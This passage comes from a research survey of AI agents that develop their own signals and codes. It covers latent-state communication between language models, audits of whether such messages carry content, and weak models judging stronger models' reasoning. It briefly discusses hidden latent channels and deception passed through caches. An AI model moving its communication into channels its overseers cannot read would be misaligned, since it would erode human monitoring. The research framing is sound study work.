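Lowe and colleagues found a case in which agents signal even though no one listens. In each round, two agents see a new table of payoffs, exchange messages, and then each choose an action. The researchers measured how much an agent's message revealed about its own next action, where 0 means nothing.

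| Version, with two actions per agent | How much the message revealed |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 |
| Each agent receives random symbols in place of the real messages | 0.198 |
| No training of the part that produces messages | 0.171 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 |

The messages were just as informative when nobody received them. In the normal design, the same layers prepared both the action and the message. Training sorted the internal states in those layers by the action the agent was about to take, and the messages reflected this sorting as a side effect. When separate networks handled the action and the message, the effect almost disappeared.

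The receivers didn't need the messages, because they could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoffs. Changing a message had almost no effect on the receiver in 89% of games with two actions per agent and 99.9% of games with eight. Such messages have at most what Grice called natural meaning, as when spots mean measles.

### Measuring influence

*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand", and a receiver that merely reacts to nonsense would meet it. Lowe and colleagues also warn against testing for useful communication by switching the messages off, because neural networks often fail when their input looks unusual, even if the missing part contained no useful information.

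It is better to replace a message with others that the sender might have sent. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to define the causal influence of a message m in a situation s:

influence = Σₐ p(a | m, s) log [p(a | m, s) / p(a | s)].

The sum runs over the receiver's possible actions a. The term p(a | m, s) is the probability of an action given the actual message, and p(a | s) is its average probability over all the messages the sender might have sent.

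Suppose the robot from the two-door game goes left 90% of the time after a high beep and 10% of the time after a low one. If both beeps are equally likely, it goes left half the time overall. The influence of a high beep is then 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If the robot ignored the beeps, the influence would be 0.

A test of whether a receiver uses messages has to hold the situation fixed. Lowe and colleagues describe a sender that always announces its next move truthfully and a receiver that always makes the best reply. Because the payoffs vary, the best reply to the same announcement varies from round to round. Averaged over many rounds, the receiver's actions would look unrelated to the messages, even though it used every one.

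Jaques and colleagues also used influence as a reward. Their agents collected apples in a simulated world, and got more as a group if they cooperated. Rewarding agents for sending influential messages raised the group's total for most of training. The messages were probably useful, because the receivers learned how to act using only the apples they collected themselves as a reward, and could ignore messages that didn't help. Influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of time steps, so the receivers seem to have listened selectively.

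Agents that were more open to influence tended to collect more apples. The correlations were 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other, across 100 combinations of settings and starting weights. This fits the idea that listening helped them, but some settings might have produced agents that were both better at listening and better at collecting apples.

In another experiment, the agents could not send messages, but a signal emerged anyway. One agent, rewarded for influencing others, stood still unless it was heading for an apple. Another agent that saw it move could therefore tell that there was an apple outside its own field of view.

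Measuring influence still doesn't show whether an agent is using a message or misusing it. The robot's beeps would have the same influence of 0.53 bits with the opposite code, so one also has to measure the payoff.

### Unfamiliar partners

Researchers can test whether a code works outside the pair that developed it by matching the sender from one pair with the receiver from another.

Suppose, in an idealized case, that there are n equally likely states and each pair has settled at random on one of the n! perfect codes. Any given signal has a 1/n chance of meaning the same thing in both codes, so the new receiver will be right 1/n of the time on average, which is no better than guessing. With ten states, both original pairs would score 100% and the mixed pairs would average 10%.

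Real agents' codes aren't completely random, because networks with the same design may well learn to draw similar distinctions when given the same photos. But the symbol for each side of a distinction is still arbitrary. A receiver that switched partners could therefore be wrong nearly every time, like the robot with the opposite code.

One remedy, used in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers*, is to randomize the channel during training. If a program kept relabeling the symbols, for example, agents couldn't learn that A means "left". They could still use patterns that survive relabeling, such as sending the same symbol twice for "left" and two different symbols for "right". Agents would have fewer codes to choose from, so strangers would be more likely to agree, though they could still pick opposite ones.

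Another remedy is to borrow from a language that strangers already know. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a sender half on naming photos with ordinary English labels and half on the game. They then showed people 298 pairs of new photos, each with the word for the sender's symbol, and asked which photo the word fit better. People chose the target 68% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Most of the photos showed nothing the sender had a word for, so it had to use words for other things. It used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people who saw that pair chose the sea.

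### Facebook's negotiation bots

The best-known story about machines inventing a language comes from an experiment in which the new language was an unwanted side effect. Snopes records the version that spread in July 2017, in which alarmed researchers hurriedly abandoned a chatbot program after realizing the bots were inventing their own language.

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes bots that bargain over books, hats and balls, each with its own private values for the items. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One bot then practiced against another and learned from how many points it won. The researchers report that updating both bots during practice "led to divergence from human language", so they kept one fixed and gave the other a round of learning from human dialogues after every four rounds of learning from points.

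The researchers had changed the training procedure and carried on, and they had said so before the headlines appeared. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, also says that they reprogrammed the bots and that reports of a shutdown were wrong. According to The Independent, Mike Lewis said they wanted "bots who could talk to people". The final bots could, and few of the people they negotiated with seemed to notice that they were machines. The bot that won the most points in practice averaged 4.6 points against people, who averaged 4.2, but it negotiated stubbornly and reached a deal only 57% of the time.

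The bots drifted from English because practice rewarded them for points and not for good English. Global News quotes an example from Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, in which a bot says "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. If the bots did this, they had a code. But odd text alone doesn't show that they had one, since the agents in Lowe's experiment also produced patterned messages that no agent used. One could test for a code by deleting three of the five words and checking whether the other bot now offered two copies.

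### Groups that agree on a name

Language models can also settle on a convention in large groups. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used groups of 24 to 200 copies of the same model. A program repeatedly picked two copies at random, and each chose a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw a record of its own last five rounds, and its instructions didn't mention a group.

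When 24 copies of a model chose among ten letters, they all came to use the same letter. This happened with all four models tested, and with three of them it happened by about the 15th round. Groups of 200 copies also reached agreement.

In a version with only the letters Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Their behavior in less clear situations gave the group a bias that no individual had shown at first. A copy that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this made the group more likely to settle on M.

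Copies that always used the other letter could also make a group abandon the letter it had settled on. These copies had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be repeating material about such games from their training data. They showed the instructions to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and the strategy of repeating a successful choice. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models they asked all identified it as a two-player game. If every copy had stuck with its first successful letter, as the two-player reading suggests, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group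 would never have agreed. They add that a model following a memorized script would not have switched to a minority's choice.

The reply makes it unlikely that the models were just reproducing a known outcome. But it isn't a reason to credit them with understanding, because a simple mathematical model of agents that remember and reuse names, without any language, produced much the same curves as the language models.

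More importantly, the "names" in this experiment don't refer to anything. In the referential game, the sender knows which photo is the target and the receiver needs to find out, but here neither player knows anything the other needs. Agreeing on M is a convention, like driving on the right. The group could go on to use M for communication, but the experiment didn't require that. To test understanding, an experiment would have to make the letter stand for an object, then check whether a copy that had never seen the object could use the letter to find it.

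### Language models that invent codes

More recent experiments put language models in referential games and forbid them to use ordinary language. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) has a sender and a receiver build a code from letters, with different kinds of memory for past rounds. The sender's instructions are to use the same code for the same type of object and different codes for different objects. A model that does this is partly following instructions, whereas Kottur's agents had to discover everything from the reward.

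In one sample from that experiment, the sender transmitted "A B A" when the target was a small blue circle. According to its explanation, this code stood for a small *red* circle, and the receiver could identify the target "by elimination". That makes sense only if the receiver had some way to rule out the red circle. Even when a model explains its own code, researchers therefore still need to check what the receiver picks.

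*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) sets up a stricter game, in which the models' weights stay fixed and only their prompts change. An object is a string of k symbols from an alphabet of size W, and a message is a string of l symbols from a different alphabet of size V. V^l must be at least W^k so that every object can have its own message. Both alphabets consist of scrambled symbols, so the sender can't copy the object into the message. Neither model sees the other's rule for using the symbols.

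Two agents must settle on the same code out of a very large number of possible ones. If objects and messages are each two symbols long and each alphabet has four symbols, there are 16 objects and 16 messages, and so 16! perfect codes, about 21 trillion. Only 2 × 4! × 4! = 1,152 of them are compositional, meaning that each symbol of the message stands for one symbol of the object. If all perfect codes were equally easy to learn, agents would almost never arrive at a compositional one, which may partly explain why Kottur's agents needed so much pressure.

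Success also means less if the receiver sees the code in advance. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asks models that process both images and text to invent a language for describing pictures. In one version, the sender's language is pasted into the receiver's prompt as if the receiver had written it. The receiver then has, in effect, a dictionary, so a correct choice shows that it can use one. In another version, the receiver invents its own variant, which makes the sender more like a stranger. Success in that version would require the two models' inventions to be similar already, perhaps because the models learned from similar text.

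Language models that are free to use English may not develop private codes. When two people repeatedly describe the same odd shapes to each other, they soon settle on short labels that suit the two of them, which psychologists call conceptual pacts. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) finds that pairs of GPT-5 agents succeed at this task without forming such pacts. The agents had fewer opportunities than people to shorten their descriptions, but the difference was already visible at the second mention, when people used shorter descriptions and the agents hardly changed theirs. The agents' wordy descriptions are less efficient than a pact, but a new partner who reads English should have little trouble understanding them.

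## Experiments in which models exchange internal states instead of words

Language models that work together usually write to each other in English. The sender turns its internal states into tokens, and the receiver turns the tokens back into internal states. Since 2023, researchers have also tried passing the states directly, which they call latent communication. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen such methods and gives the usual argument for them, which is that a token carries at most 15 to 17 bits of information, while an internal state has room for more than 40,000.

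This comparison measures how much information a message could hold, but a receiver may be able to use very little of that information. A photograph of a page of Chinese takes up far more bits than an English translation, but it is less useful to someone who reads only English.

### What the sender passes on

Some methods send weighted averages of word vectors, the generic lists of numbers that tokens start with. If the sender gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%, a method called CIPHER sends 0.6 times the vector for "left" plus 0.4 times the vector for "right". Sending only one word would hide the sender's uncertainty.

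Other methods pass hidden states from later layers, which also reflect the context.

A third group passes the KV cache, a model's stored attention memory. At every layer, attention uses two lists of numbers for each token: a key, which helps determine how much weight the token gets, and a value, which goes into the weighted mix. The cache stores both so that the model doesn't have to reread the whole text for every new token. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) puts its size at 144 KiB per token for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, so a 40,000-token document takes up about 5.9 gigabytes.

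LatentMAS, a system by Zou and colleagues, passes whole key-value caches between copies of one model. The sender reads the problem, then runs for some steps by feeding its last hidden state back in as its next input, without choosing any tokens. Software then puts the sender's cache in front of the receiver's own, and the receiver continues roughly as if it had processed everything the sender had. In Grice's terms, the cache is more like a photograph than a drawing, because its effect doesn't depend on the receiver recognizing an intention behind it. The receiver also doesn't have to interpret an unfamiliar code, since it is a copy of the sender.

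Rossi and colleagues' own method sends only the parts of the sender's states that are relevant to the receiver's question. In one test, three agents read different Wikipedia articles, and a fourth had to answer questions such as how high the highest points are in the five largest US states. With Qwen3 8B, the fourth agent got 55.3% of the questions right, versus 40.7% when the others sent written reports. But the selected parts mostly correspond to passages in the articles, and the researchers note that the sender could transmit the tokens of those passages instead. The improvement may therefore come largely from quoting the right passages rather than summarizing them.

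### Interlat's adapter

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, built a system called Interlat in which the receiver has to learn to use the sender's states. They tested it mainly on household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home that a model explores by typing commands such as "open", "take" and "heat". It works like this:

1. The sender writes a plan for the task. Software records its last-layer hidden state just before each token of the plan, which gives a sequence h₁, …, h_L.
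2. An adapter, a small network with one attention layer and one projection layer, rescales and transforms these states.
3. Software inserts the results into the receiver's input in the places where word vectors would normally go, between two special markers.
4. The receiver processes them along with the description of the task and chooses commands.

The receiver and the adapter train together to minimize

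L = L(task) + λ₁L(separation) + λ₂L(alignment).

The task term rewards correct commands. The separation term rewards the receiver for making different predictions when the states come from a different task. The receiver could satisfy this term by reacting arbitrarily to wrong messages, so the alignment term keeps its predictions close to those it would make if given the plan in English. During training, the researchers also replace a varying share of the states with the plan's word vectors, which gives the receiver some familiar input to start from.

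The table shows how often a receiver based on Qwen2.5 7B completed its tasks.

| What the receiver got | Familiar kinds of task | New kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's states | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| The plan in English | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| States from a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| Random numbers with the same mean and covariance as the states | 65.7% | 64.9% |
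| The sender's states, in a version without the adapter | 4.1% | 4.5% |

On familiar tasks, the right states helped and states from another task didn't, so the receiver was apparently using their content. This difference arose partly because the separation term had trained the receiver to treat wrong messages differently. On new tasks, random numbers did almost as well as the real states, so there is only weak evidence that the receiver was using what the sender had worked out. A separately trained model that read plans in English also did almost as well, with 67.1% on familiar tasks and 64.9% on new ones.

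The adapter is essential even though the sender was an instruction-tuned version of the receiver. A model's last layer produces states suited to choosing the next token, while its first layer normally takes word vectors, so the sender's raw states are unusual input for the receiver.

A receiver can also learn to use the states of a less closely related model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B completed 71.0% of familiar tasks after training on Qwen's states, and 70.7% after training on states from its own family. But this skill doesn't carry over to other senders. *LatBridge* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Interlat on pairs of much smaller models and then replaced the sender. A Qwen receiver's accuracy on math problems fell from 12.0% to 0.67%, close to the 0.5% it scored with no message. Performance also drops when agents that invented a code together are paired with new partners.

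One method connects every model to a single fixed "bridge" model, so that replacing a sender means training only one new adapter. Its accuracy on math problems averaged 14.8% across eight combinations of small models. A faster version builds the receiver's input directly from the bridge's task prompt, and was on average at least as accurate. Its success therefore need not depend on anything the sender computed.

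### Why one model's states should mean anything to another

Two networks trained separately need not use the same numbers to represent the same things. Dar (2025) remarks in *mini-vec2vec* that one model's output looks like gibberish to another. But the relations among their states may still match. If one model had Nonzero's toy map of animals and another had the same map with the axes swapped, the distances between animals would be the same in both. However, the second model's coordinates for a rattlesnake would represent a fast and fairly harmless animal on the first model's map.

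Dar describes a solution by Moschella and colleagues called relative representations. The two sides agree on some examples, or anchors, a₁, …, aₖ, and describe everything else by its similarity to them:

r(z) = [sim(E(z), E(a₁)), …, sim(E(z), E(aₖ))].

Here E(z) is a model's list of numbers for the item z, and sim is usually the cosine of the angle between two lists. With the scorpion and the tiger as anchors, the rattlesnake becomes (1.00, 0.91) on both maps. The method has to start with a small dictionary that identifies the anchors on both maps.

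How well this works depends on how similar the relations are. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of different networks become more alike as the networks grow, even if one learns from images and the other from text, supposedly because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. If so, capable machines would have much in common before they exchanged any messages.

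Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity measures give higher scores for larger networks, even when the networks' representations are unrelated. Representations made of more numbers leave more room for chance correlations. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that means 768 comparisons, any of which could produce a high score by chance.

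Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling how items in one model were paired with items in the other and measuring how high the scores got by chance. After the correction, measures that compare the overall layout of two models' representations mostly stopped rising with model size. But models still shared close neighbors at rates well above chance. With 1,001 items, two models would share on average only 1% of an item's ten nearest neighbors by chance. The distances to those neighbors did not match in the same way. On the toy map, the scorpion might be the rattlesnake's closest neighbor in both models, but at different distances.

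*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that these measures differ both in scale, from small neighborhoods to the whole space, and in whether they compare which items are near each other or how far apart they are. The results therefore don't show that agreement exists only at small scales. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more philosophical objection, that similar patterns might be spurious correlations unless something determines what the states are about. It recommends studying what representations do in a task, which is close to the use condition for representation.

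### Translation without a dictionary

Some of the best evidence for shared structure comes from vec2vec, a translator that learns without paired examples. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it on text embeddings, each a single list of numbers that represents a whole passage. They gave it a million embeddings from each of two models, with no passages in common.

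The toy map shows how this could be possible. The three distances between the animals are about 3.2, 7.3 and 9.4. Someone given the three points from each map without labels could match them up, because only the rattlesnake has one neighbor at 3.2 and another at 7.3. When the passages on each side differ, vec2vec can't match individual points like this, but it can match larger patterns.

The translator consists of two functions, F₁ from the first model's space to the second's and F₂ back again. Training penalizes round trips that don't return to their starting point, by the amount ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖². This isn't enough, since a translator that turned coffee into beer and back would pass. Training therefore also uses other networks that classify embeddings as translated or real, and the translator learns to produce embeddings that they misclassify as real. A further penalty applies when translation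 changes how similar passages are to each other. Without this penalty, the share of passages that the translator matched correctly for one pair of models fell from 91% to 0%.

When embeddings were translated between two models, Granite and GTR, 99% of the translations were closer to the correct embedding than to any of 8,191 others. But the average cosine between a translation and the correct embedding was only 0.80, an angle of about 37 degrees. This fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that different models' embeddings are more alike in which items are neighbors than in the distances between items.

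The results varied much more outside the kind of text used for training. On medical records, the same pair of models scored 60%, and some pairs scored 1%. Translations to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, were correct 0% to 72% of the time. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

Dar replaced vec2vec with a much simpler procedure. It clusters each model's embeddings, matches clusters between the models by comparing the similarities among each model's own clusters, and fits a linear map close to a rotation. This worked as well or better with 60,000 embeddings instead of two million, so the models' embeddings apparently differed in little more than their choice of axes.

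This is impressive, and such a method would have helped Quine's linguist. But all these models process text for similar purposes, so the result is weak evidence about machines with very different training. Researchers also built and trained the translator as a separate system, and neither of the original models received or used a message.

### Replacing the message

When the sender and the receiver are copies of the same model, no translation is necessary, but it can still be hard to tell what a message does. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, examined LatentMAS by changing what reached the receiver while keeping everything else the same. They compared four conditions:

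- no message
- a message that the sender had produced for another problem in the same test, of about the same length
- a message that the receiver had produced itself, using the same amount of computation
- the real message

Let U stand for the receiver's accuracy. Adding and subtracting U(other), its accuracy with a message about another problem, gives

U(real) − U(none) = [U(other) − U(none)] + [U(real) − U(other)].

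The left side is the overall effect of the message. The first bracket is the other-message effect, which can't depend on anything specific to the current problem. The second bracket is the content effect, the advantage of getting the right message instead of a wrong one.

The table gives the results in percentage points. GSM8K consists of school math problems, MATH-500 of competition problems, and ARC-Challenge of multiple-choice science questions.

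| Test | Qwen3 model | Problems × runs | Overall effect | Other-message effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | 8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500 | 4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | 8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

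On GSM8K, a message about another problem lowered the 4B model's accuracy, but having the right content made up for most of the loss, so the overall effect of messages was small. The 95% confidence intervals for the loss and for the gain from the right content both exclude zero. For the 8B model, the signs are reversed, but that may well be noise, since 2.29 points is fewer than three answers out of 120.

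On MATH-500, the 4B model gained 15 points. More than half of this gain also appeared when the message was about another problem, so the sender's reasoning about the problem doesn't explain all of it. The interval for the content effect, the extra gain from a message about the right problem, runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, so its size is very uncertain. The intervals for the 8B model and for ARC-Challenge include zero.

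Comparing the real messages with self-generated ones tests whether a separate sender adds anything. On GSM8K, the 4B model did 2 points worse with the real message than with its own, though the interval includes zero. On MATH-500, the 8B model did 10 points better with the real message (2.5 to 20). It had the same advantage over no message, so its own messages did not improve its score, while messages about other problems raised it by 8.13 points. Most of the sender's contribution therefore did not depend on the particular problem. One possible explanation is that any message that made the receiver write less might have helped, because the receiver could write at most 2,048 tokens, including its reasoning, and got no credit if it ran out before answering.

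*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) reports a larger test of LatentMAS, with 500 questions and five runs per condition. On GSM8K, Qwen3 8B got 93.68% right both with the real message and with a message about another problem. The 4B model did better with the real message, but by 1.52 points rather than 5.17. Across seven combinations of models and tests, the researchers could rule out an advantage for the real message as large as the 2.8% average improvement reported for LatentMAS.

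Their results also show why the choice of control matters. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered scores on medical exam questions by 14.7 points, while replacing it with another question's cache lowered them by only 0.4. A comparison with zeros alone would have suggested that the cache's content mattered a great deal.

### Giving each agent part of the facts

A content effect near zero could mean that the message carries nothing useful, or that the receiver didn't need it. A model that can solve 94% of the problems can gain little from a copy of itself. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can give the sender facts that the receiver needs and can't get any other way. If the receiver then answers correctly more often than it could by guessing, the information must have come through the message.

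Cheng and colleagues gave the sender four invented facts, one of which was that "invyqqz" keeps the signal word "zevrlel". The receiver had to pick which of four names went with a given word. With LatentMAS, Qwen3 8B was right every time, compared with 23% to 25% of the time when the sender was given irrelevant facts instead. The relay could evidently carry precise information, even though it had made no difference on GSM8K.

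Two other systems did much worse on this test. KVComm, which passes the cache for only some of the layers, reached about 32%, compared with 23% for messages from other examples. C2C, which uses a trained network to convert one model's cache for a different model (here from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3), scored 23% whether the message came from the same example or a different one. Matching invented words requires exact details, so C2C may still convey the topic of a text.

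*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary science questions from a test called QASC. The agents are diffusion language models, which start with a blank answer and fill in and revise it over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Each question has eight possible answers and comes with two facts that together support the right one. Each agent got one of the facts along with four distracting statements. The sender compressed its internal state into four lists of 128 numbers, and a trained adapter turned these into an input for the receiver.

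On 1,000 questions, the receiver got 72.6% right with no message, 80.8% with the right messages and 46.8% with messages from another question. Zhang and Emu's equation gives

+8.2 = −25.8 + 34.0.

The content effect was 34.0 points (95% interval 30.7 to 37.2), a far more precise estimate than any in Zhang and Emu's study. But most of this effect reflects the harm done by wrong messages. The receiver could also answer most questions without help, so it needed the sender much less than in the test with invented words.

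It is also unclear how much information these messages contained. Gazzaev and colleagues trained the sender's part of the adapter to preserve the label of the correct answer, and they took the wrong messages from questions whose correct answer had a different label. A message might therefore have conveyed only "the answer is C", so the receiver may not have had to combine two facts. One could check this by sending messages from other questions whose answer is also C. If accuracy stayed near 80%, the receiver was probably using only the label.

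Another of their tasks is harder to explain this way. One agent knows which of ten slots holds the code it needs, and the other has the table of codes but doesn't know which slot to look up. The first agent therefore has to send a request and get a reply. It answered correctly 100% of the time with the proper messages, 9.8% with no messages and 0% with wrong ones. When the researchers changed the code in the table, the first agent's answer always changed to match.

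Timing mattered too. On the table task, agents scored only 10.8% with a single exchange just before the answer, because the reply depends on the request. On the science questions, they scored 87.8% with a single late exchange and 80.8% with four earlier rounds, possibly because the later exchange let each agent first work out what its own fact implied.

### Which tests of intelligibility these messages pass

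Tests of intelligibility range from whether a message has any effect on the receiver to whether the receiver can say why the sender produced it. These systems easily pass the first test, but a meaningless message can pass it too. When Cheng and colleagues filled the cache with random numbers, accuracy on GSM8K fell to almost nothing.

Swapping one real message for another also changes the receiver's behavior, at least in some cases. Qwen3 4B did better on GSM8K with the right message than with a wrong one in both audits. But in Zhang and Emu's study it did no better with the right message than with none, so this isn't evidence that it could benefit from the message. The experiments with private facts provide that evidence, since the receivers did far better than they could have by guessing.

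Results are mixed on whether a receiver can apply a message to new cases and notice errors in it. The agent with the table of codes faced a simple kind of new case, since it had to apply a request to a table it hadn't seen before. Receivers were much worse at noticing errors. When Cheng and colleagues sent Qwen3 8B a message from another example, about entirely different invented words, about 64% of its answers were the right ones for that other example. On the science questions, the receiver would have done better to ignore the wrong messages. Nobody had told these receivers that a message might be wrong, so a fairer test would warn them and check whether they could spot the wrong messages.

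None of these experiments had a receiver put a message into words for a third model that hadn't seen it. This would be a weak test for LatentMAS, because the receiver has in effect read the sender's text. It would be more informative for Interlat with a Qwen sender and a Llama receiver, or for the four short lists of numbers in the diffusion experiments.

None of these studies varied the sender's reason for sending a message either. With words, it is fairly easy to change the reason while keeping the message the same, but with internal states this may be impossible. A model instructed to deceive would pass on a cache that includes those instructions, so the receiver could detect the deception without inferring anything about the sender's intentions.

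## Experiments in which one model uses text written by another

When models communicate through text rather than internal states, a researcher can read a message, cut it short or rewrite it before passing it on. Some experiments give a weak model part of a strong model's written reasoning and measure how much it helps. Others train one model on another's output, which can change the trained model in ways unrelated to the text's subject.

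### Transfer utility

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, had twelve open models attempt 7,033 problems, which produced 84,396 pieces of written reasoning. The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and LSAT (logic puzzles for law school applicants). The researchers then did the following:

1. They kept the reasoning that had led to a right answer and split it into sentences.
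2. They cut it off after every third sentence, which gave a series of longer and longer beginnings.
3. They gave each beginning, with the problem, to two weak models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. These could write up to 1,024 more tokens before answering.
4. They computed the weak models' accuracy at depths from 2% to 100% of the reasoning and averaged the results.

They call this average first-order transfer utility:

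U(T) = (1/|X|) Σₓ μ(x),

where X is the set of depths and μ(x) is the weak models' accuracy after they have read the first x% of model T's reasoning. Here is an invented example with only four depths.

| Author of the reasoning | After 25% | After 50% | After 75% | After 100% | Transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Model B | 20% | 20% | 30% | 90% | 40% |

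The weak models end up at 90% with either author, but only A's early steps help them. In the real experiment, transfer utility ranged from 34% to 67%, depending on the author and the test. The weak models got only about 20% to 27% right on their own.

### Do better models write less useful reasoning?

Roytburg and colleagues' rankings don't support the claim in their abstract that the reasoning of the highest-performing models ranks lowest for transfer utility. The table includes seven of the twelve models, and its last column counts only beginnings in which the right answer had not yet appeared.

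| Model | Average accuracy | Rank on transfer utility | Rank before the answer appears (MATH, GPQA, LSAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 12, 12, 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 11, 10, 10 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 6, 9, 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 10, 5, 11 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 2, 4, 3 |

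The two most accurate models did rank low, but both belong to OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. The next two in accuracy ranked first and third.

The researchers also report a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility across the 36 combinations of model and test. They calculated the narrow 95% interval, −0.42 to −0.36, by resampling pieces of reasoning rather than models, so it is little help in predicting how a thirteenth model would behave.

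Much of this correlation comes from differences between the tests. The models averaged 83% accuracy on MATH and 50% on GPQA, while their transfer utility averaged 45% on MATH and 55% on GPQA. That difference alone produces a negative correlation when the tests are pooled. Within each test, the published figures give correlations of only about −0.25 (MATH), −0.14 (GPQA) and −0.06 (LSAT), none of which is distinguishable from zero with twelve models.

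Controlling for length barely changes the pooled correlation, which becomes −0.37, but length correlates strongly with transfer utility (+0.68). A tenth of OpenReasoning-32B's average reasoning on a MATH problem is about 450 tokens, while a tenth of GPT-OSS-120B's is about 60, so the weak models received far more text at the same percentage. After the researchers removed the effect of length, the new rankings agreed only moderately with the old ones on MATH (0.41) and GPQA (0.44), but well on LSAT (0.80).

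Leaked answers are another possible problem, because a weak model could copy the answer from the text. Excluding everything after the answer's first appearance left most models in similar places, with correlations between the old and new rankings of 0.87, 0.61 and 0.92 on the three tests. The main exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which fell from first to sixth on MATH, from second to ninth on GPQA and from first to fourth on LSAT, so a good part of its lead came from stating answers early.

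The choice of problems may also affect the results. According to the main text, the comparison uses only problems that all twelve models solved, but according to the appendix, it uses every problem solved by the model that wrote the reasoning. If the appendix is right, a model that can solve only easy problems would have an advantage, because the weak models would also find those problems easier.

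The data therefore support a more modest claim than the abstract's. An accurate model's reasoning can be of little use to a weaker model, and a model's accuracy is a poor predictor of whether its reasoning will help.

### Continuing an argument or copying its answer

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four weaker models reasoning written by three stronger ones, in ten cumulative portions. To separate copying from continuing, they used the same beginnings in two conditions, one where the receiver had to answer immediately and one where it could reason further first.

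When given the complete reasoning, the receivers did almost exactly as well as the models that wrote it on AIME, a math competition whose answers are whole numbers. This was true even of a receiver that solved only 16% of the problems alone. But when receivers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first successes came at or after the point where the correct answer appeared in the text, so they were mostly copying it.

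When the four receiving models could continue reasoning, 88% of first successes came before the answer appeared in the text they were reading. They must have been able to solve some of these problems anyway, since they got between 16% and 46% right alone. But accuracy generally rose as they read more, so the unfinished reasoning was helping.

Results were similar for logic puzzles whose solutions had many parts. Receivers that had to answer immediately first succeeded when, on average, 83% of the parts of the solution had appeared in the text. Receivers that could continue needed only 38%. They evidently worked out the rest from what they had read, or from that and the puzzle.

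Partial reasoning can also help a model from another family. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) reports that Alibaba's small Qwen3-0.6B began to solve new problems after receiving as little as 20% of another model's reasoning. Reasoning from a larger Qwen model helped more, but reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B also helped, despite its very different style.

A model that can continue another model's argument may still be unable to tell whether the argument is sound. Roytburg and colleagues therefore asked weak models to judge complete reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted an error into some of it and carried the error through to a wrong answer. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, Phi-3-Mini scored 87% on MATH, although it could solve only about a fifth of such problems itself. It scored 65% on LSAT and 57% on GPQA. Llama-3.2-1B scored 40% on MATH and close to 50% on the other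 two.

On MATH, Phi-3-Mini was also better at judging reasoning from models with high transfer utility. It wrongly flagged errors in their reasoning less often, with a correlation of 0.90. On GPQA, this relation disappeared after controlling for length. Checking a claim about chemistry requires some knowledge of the subject, while an algebraic step can be checked with little beyond the step itself.

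### Training a strong model to be checkable

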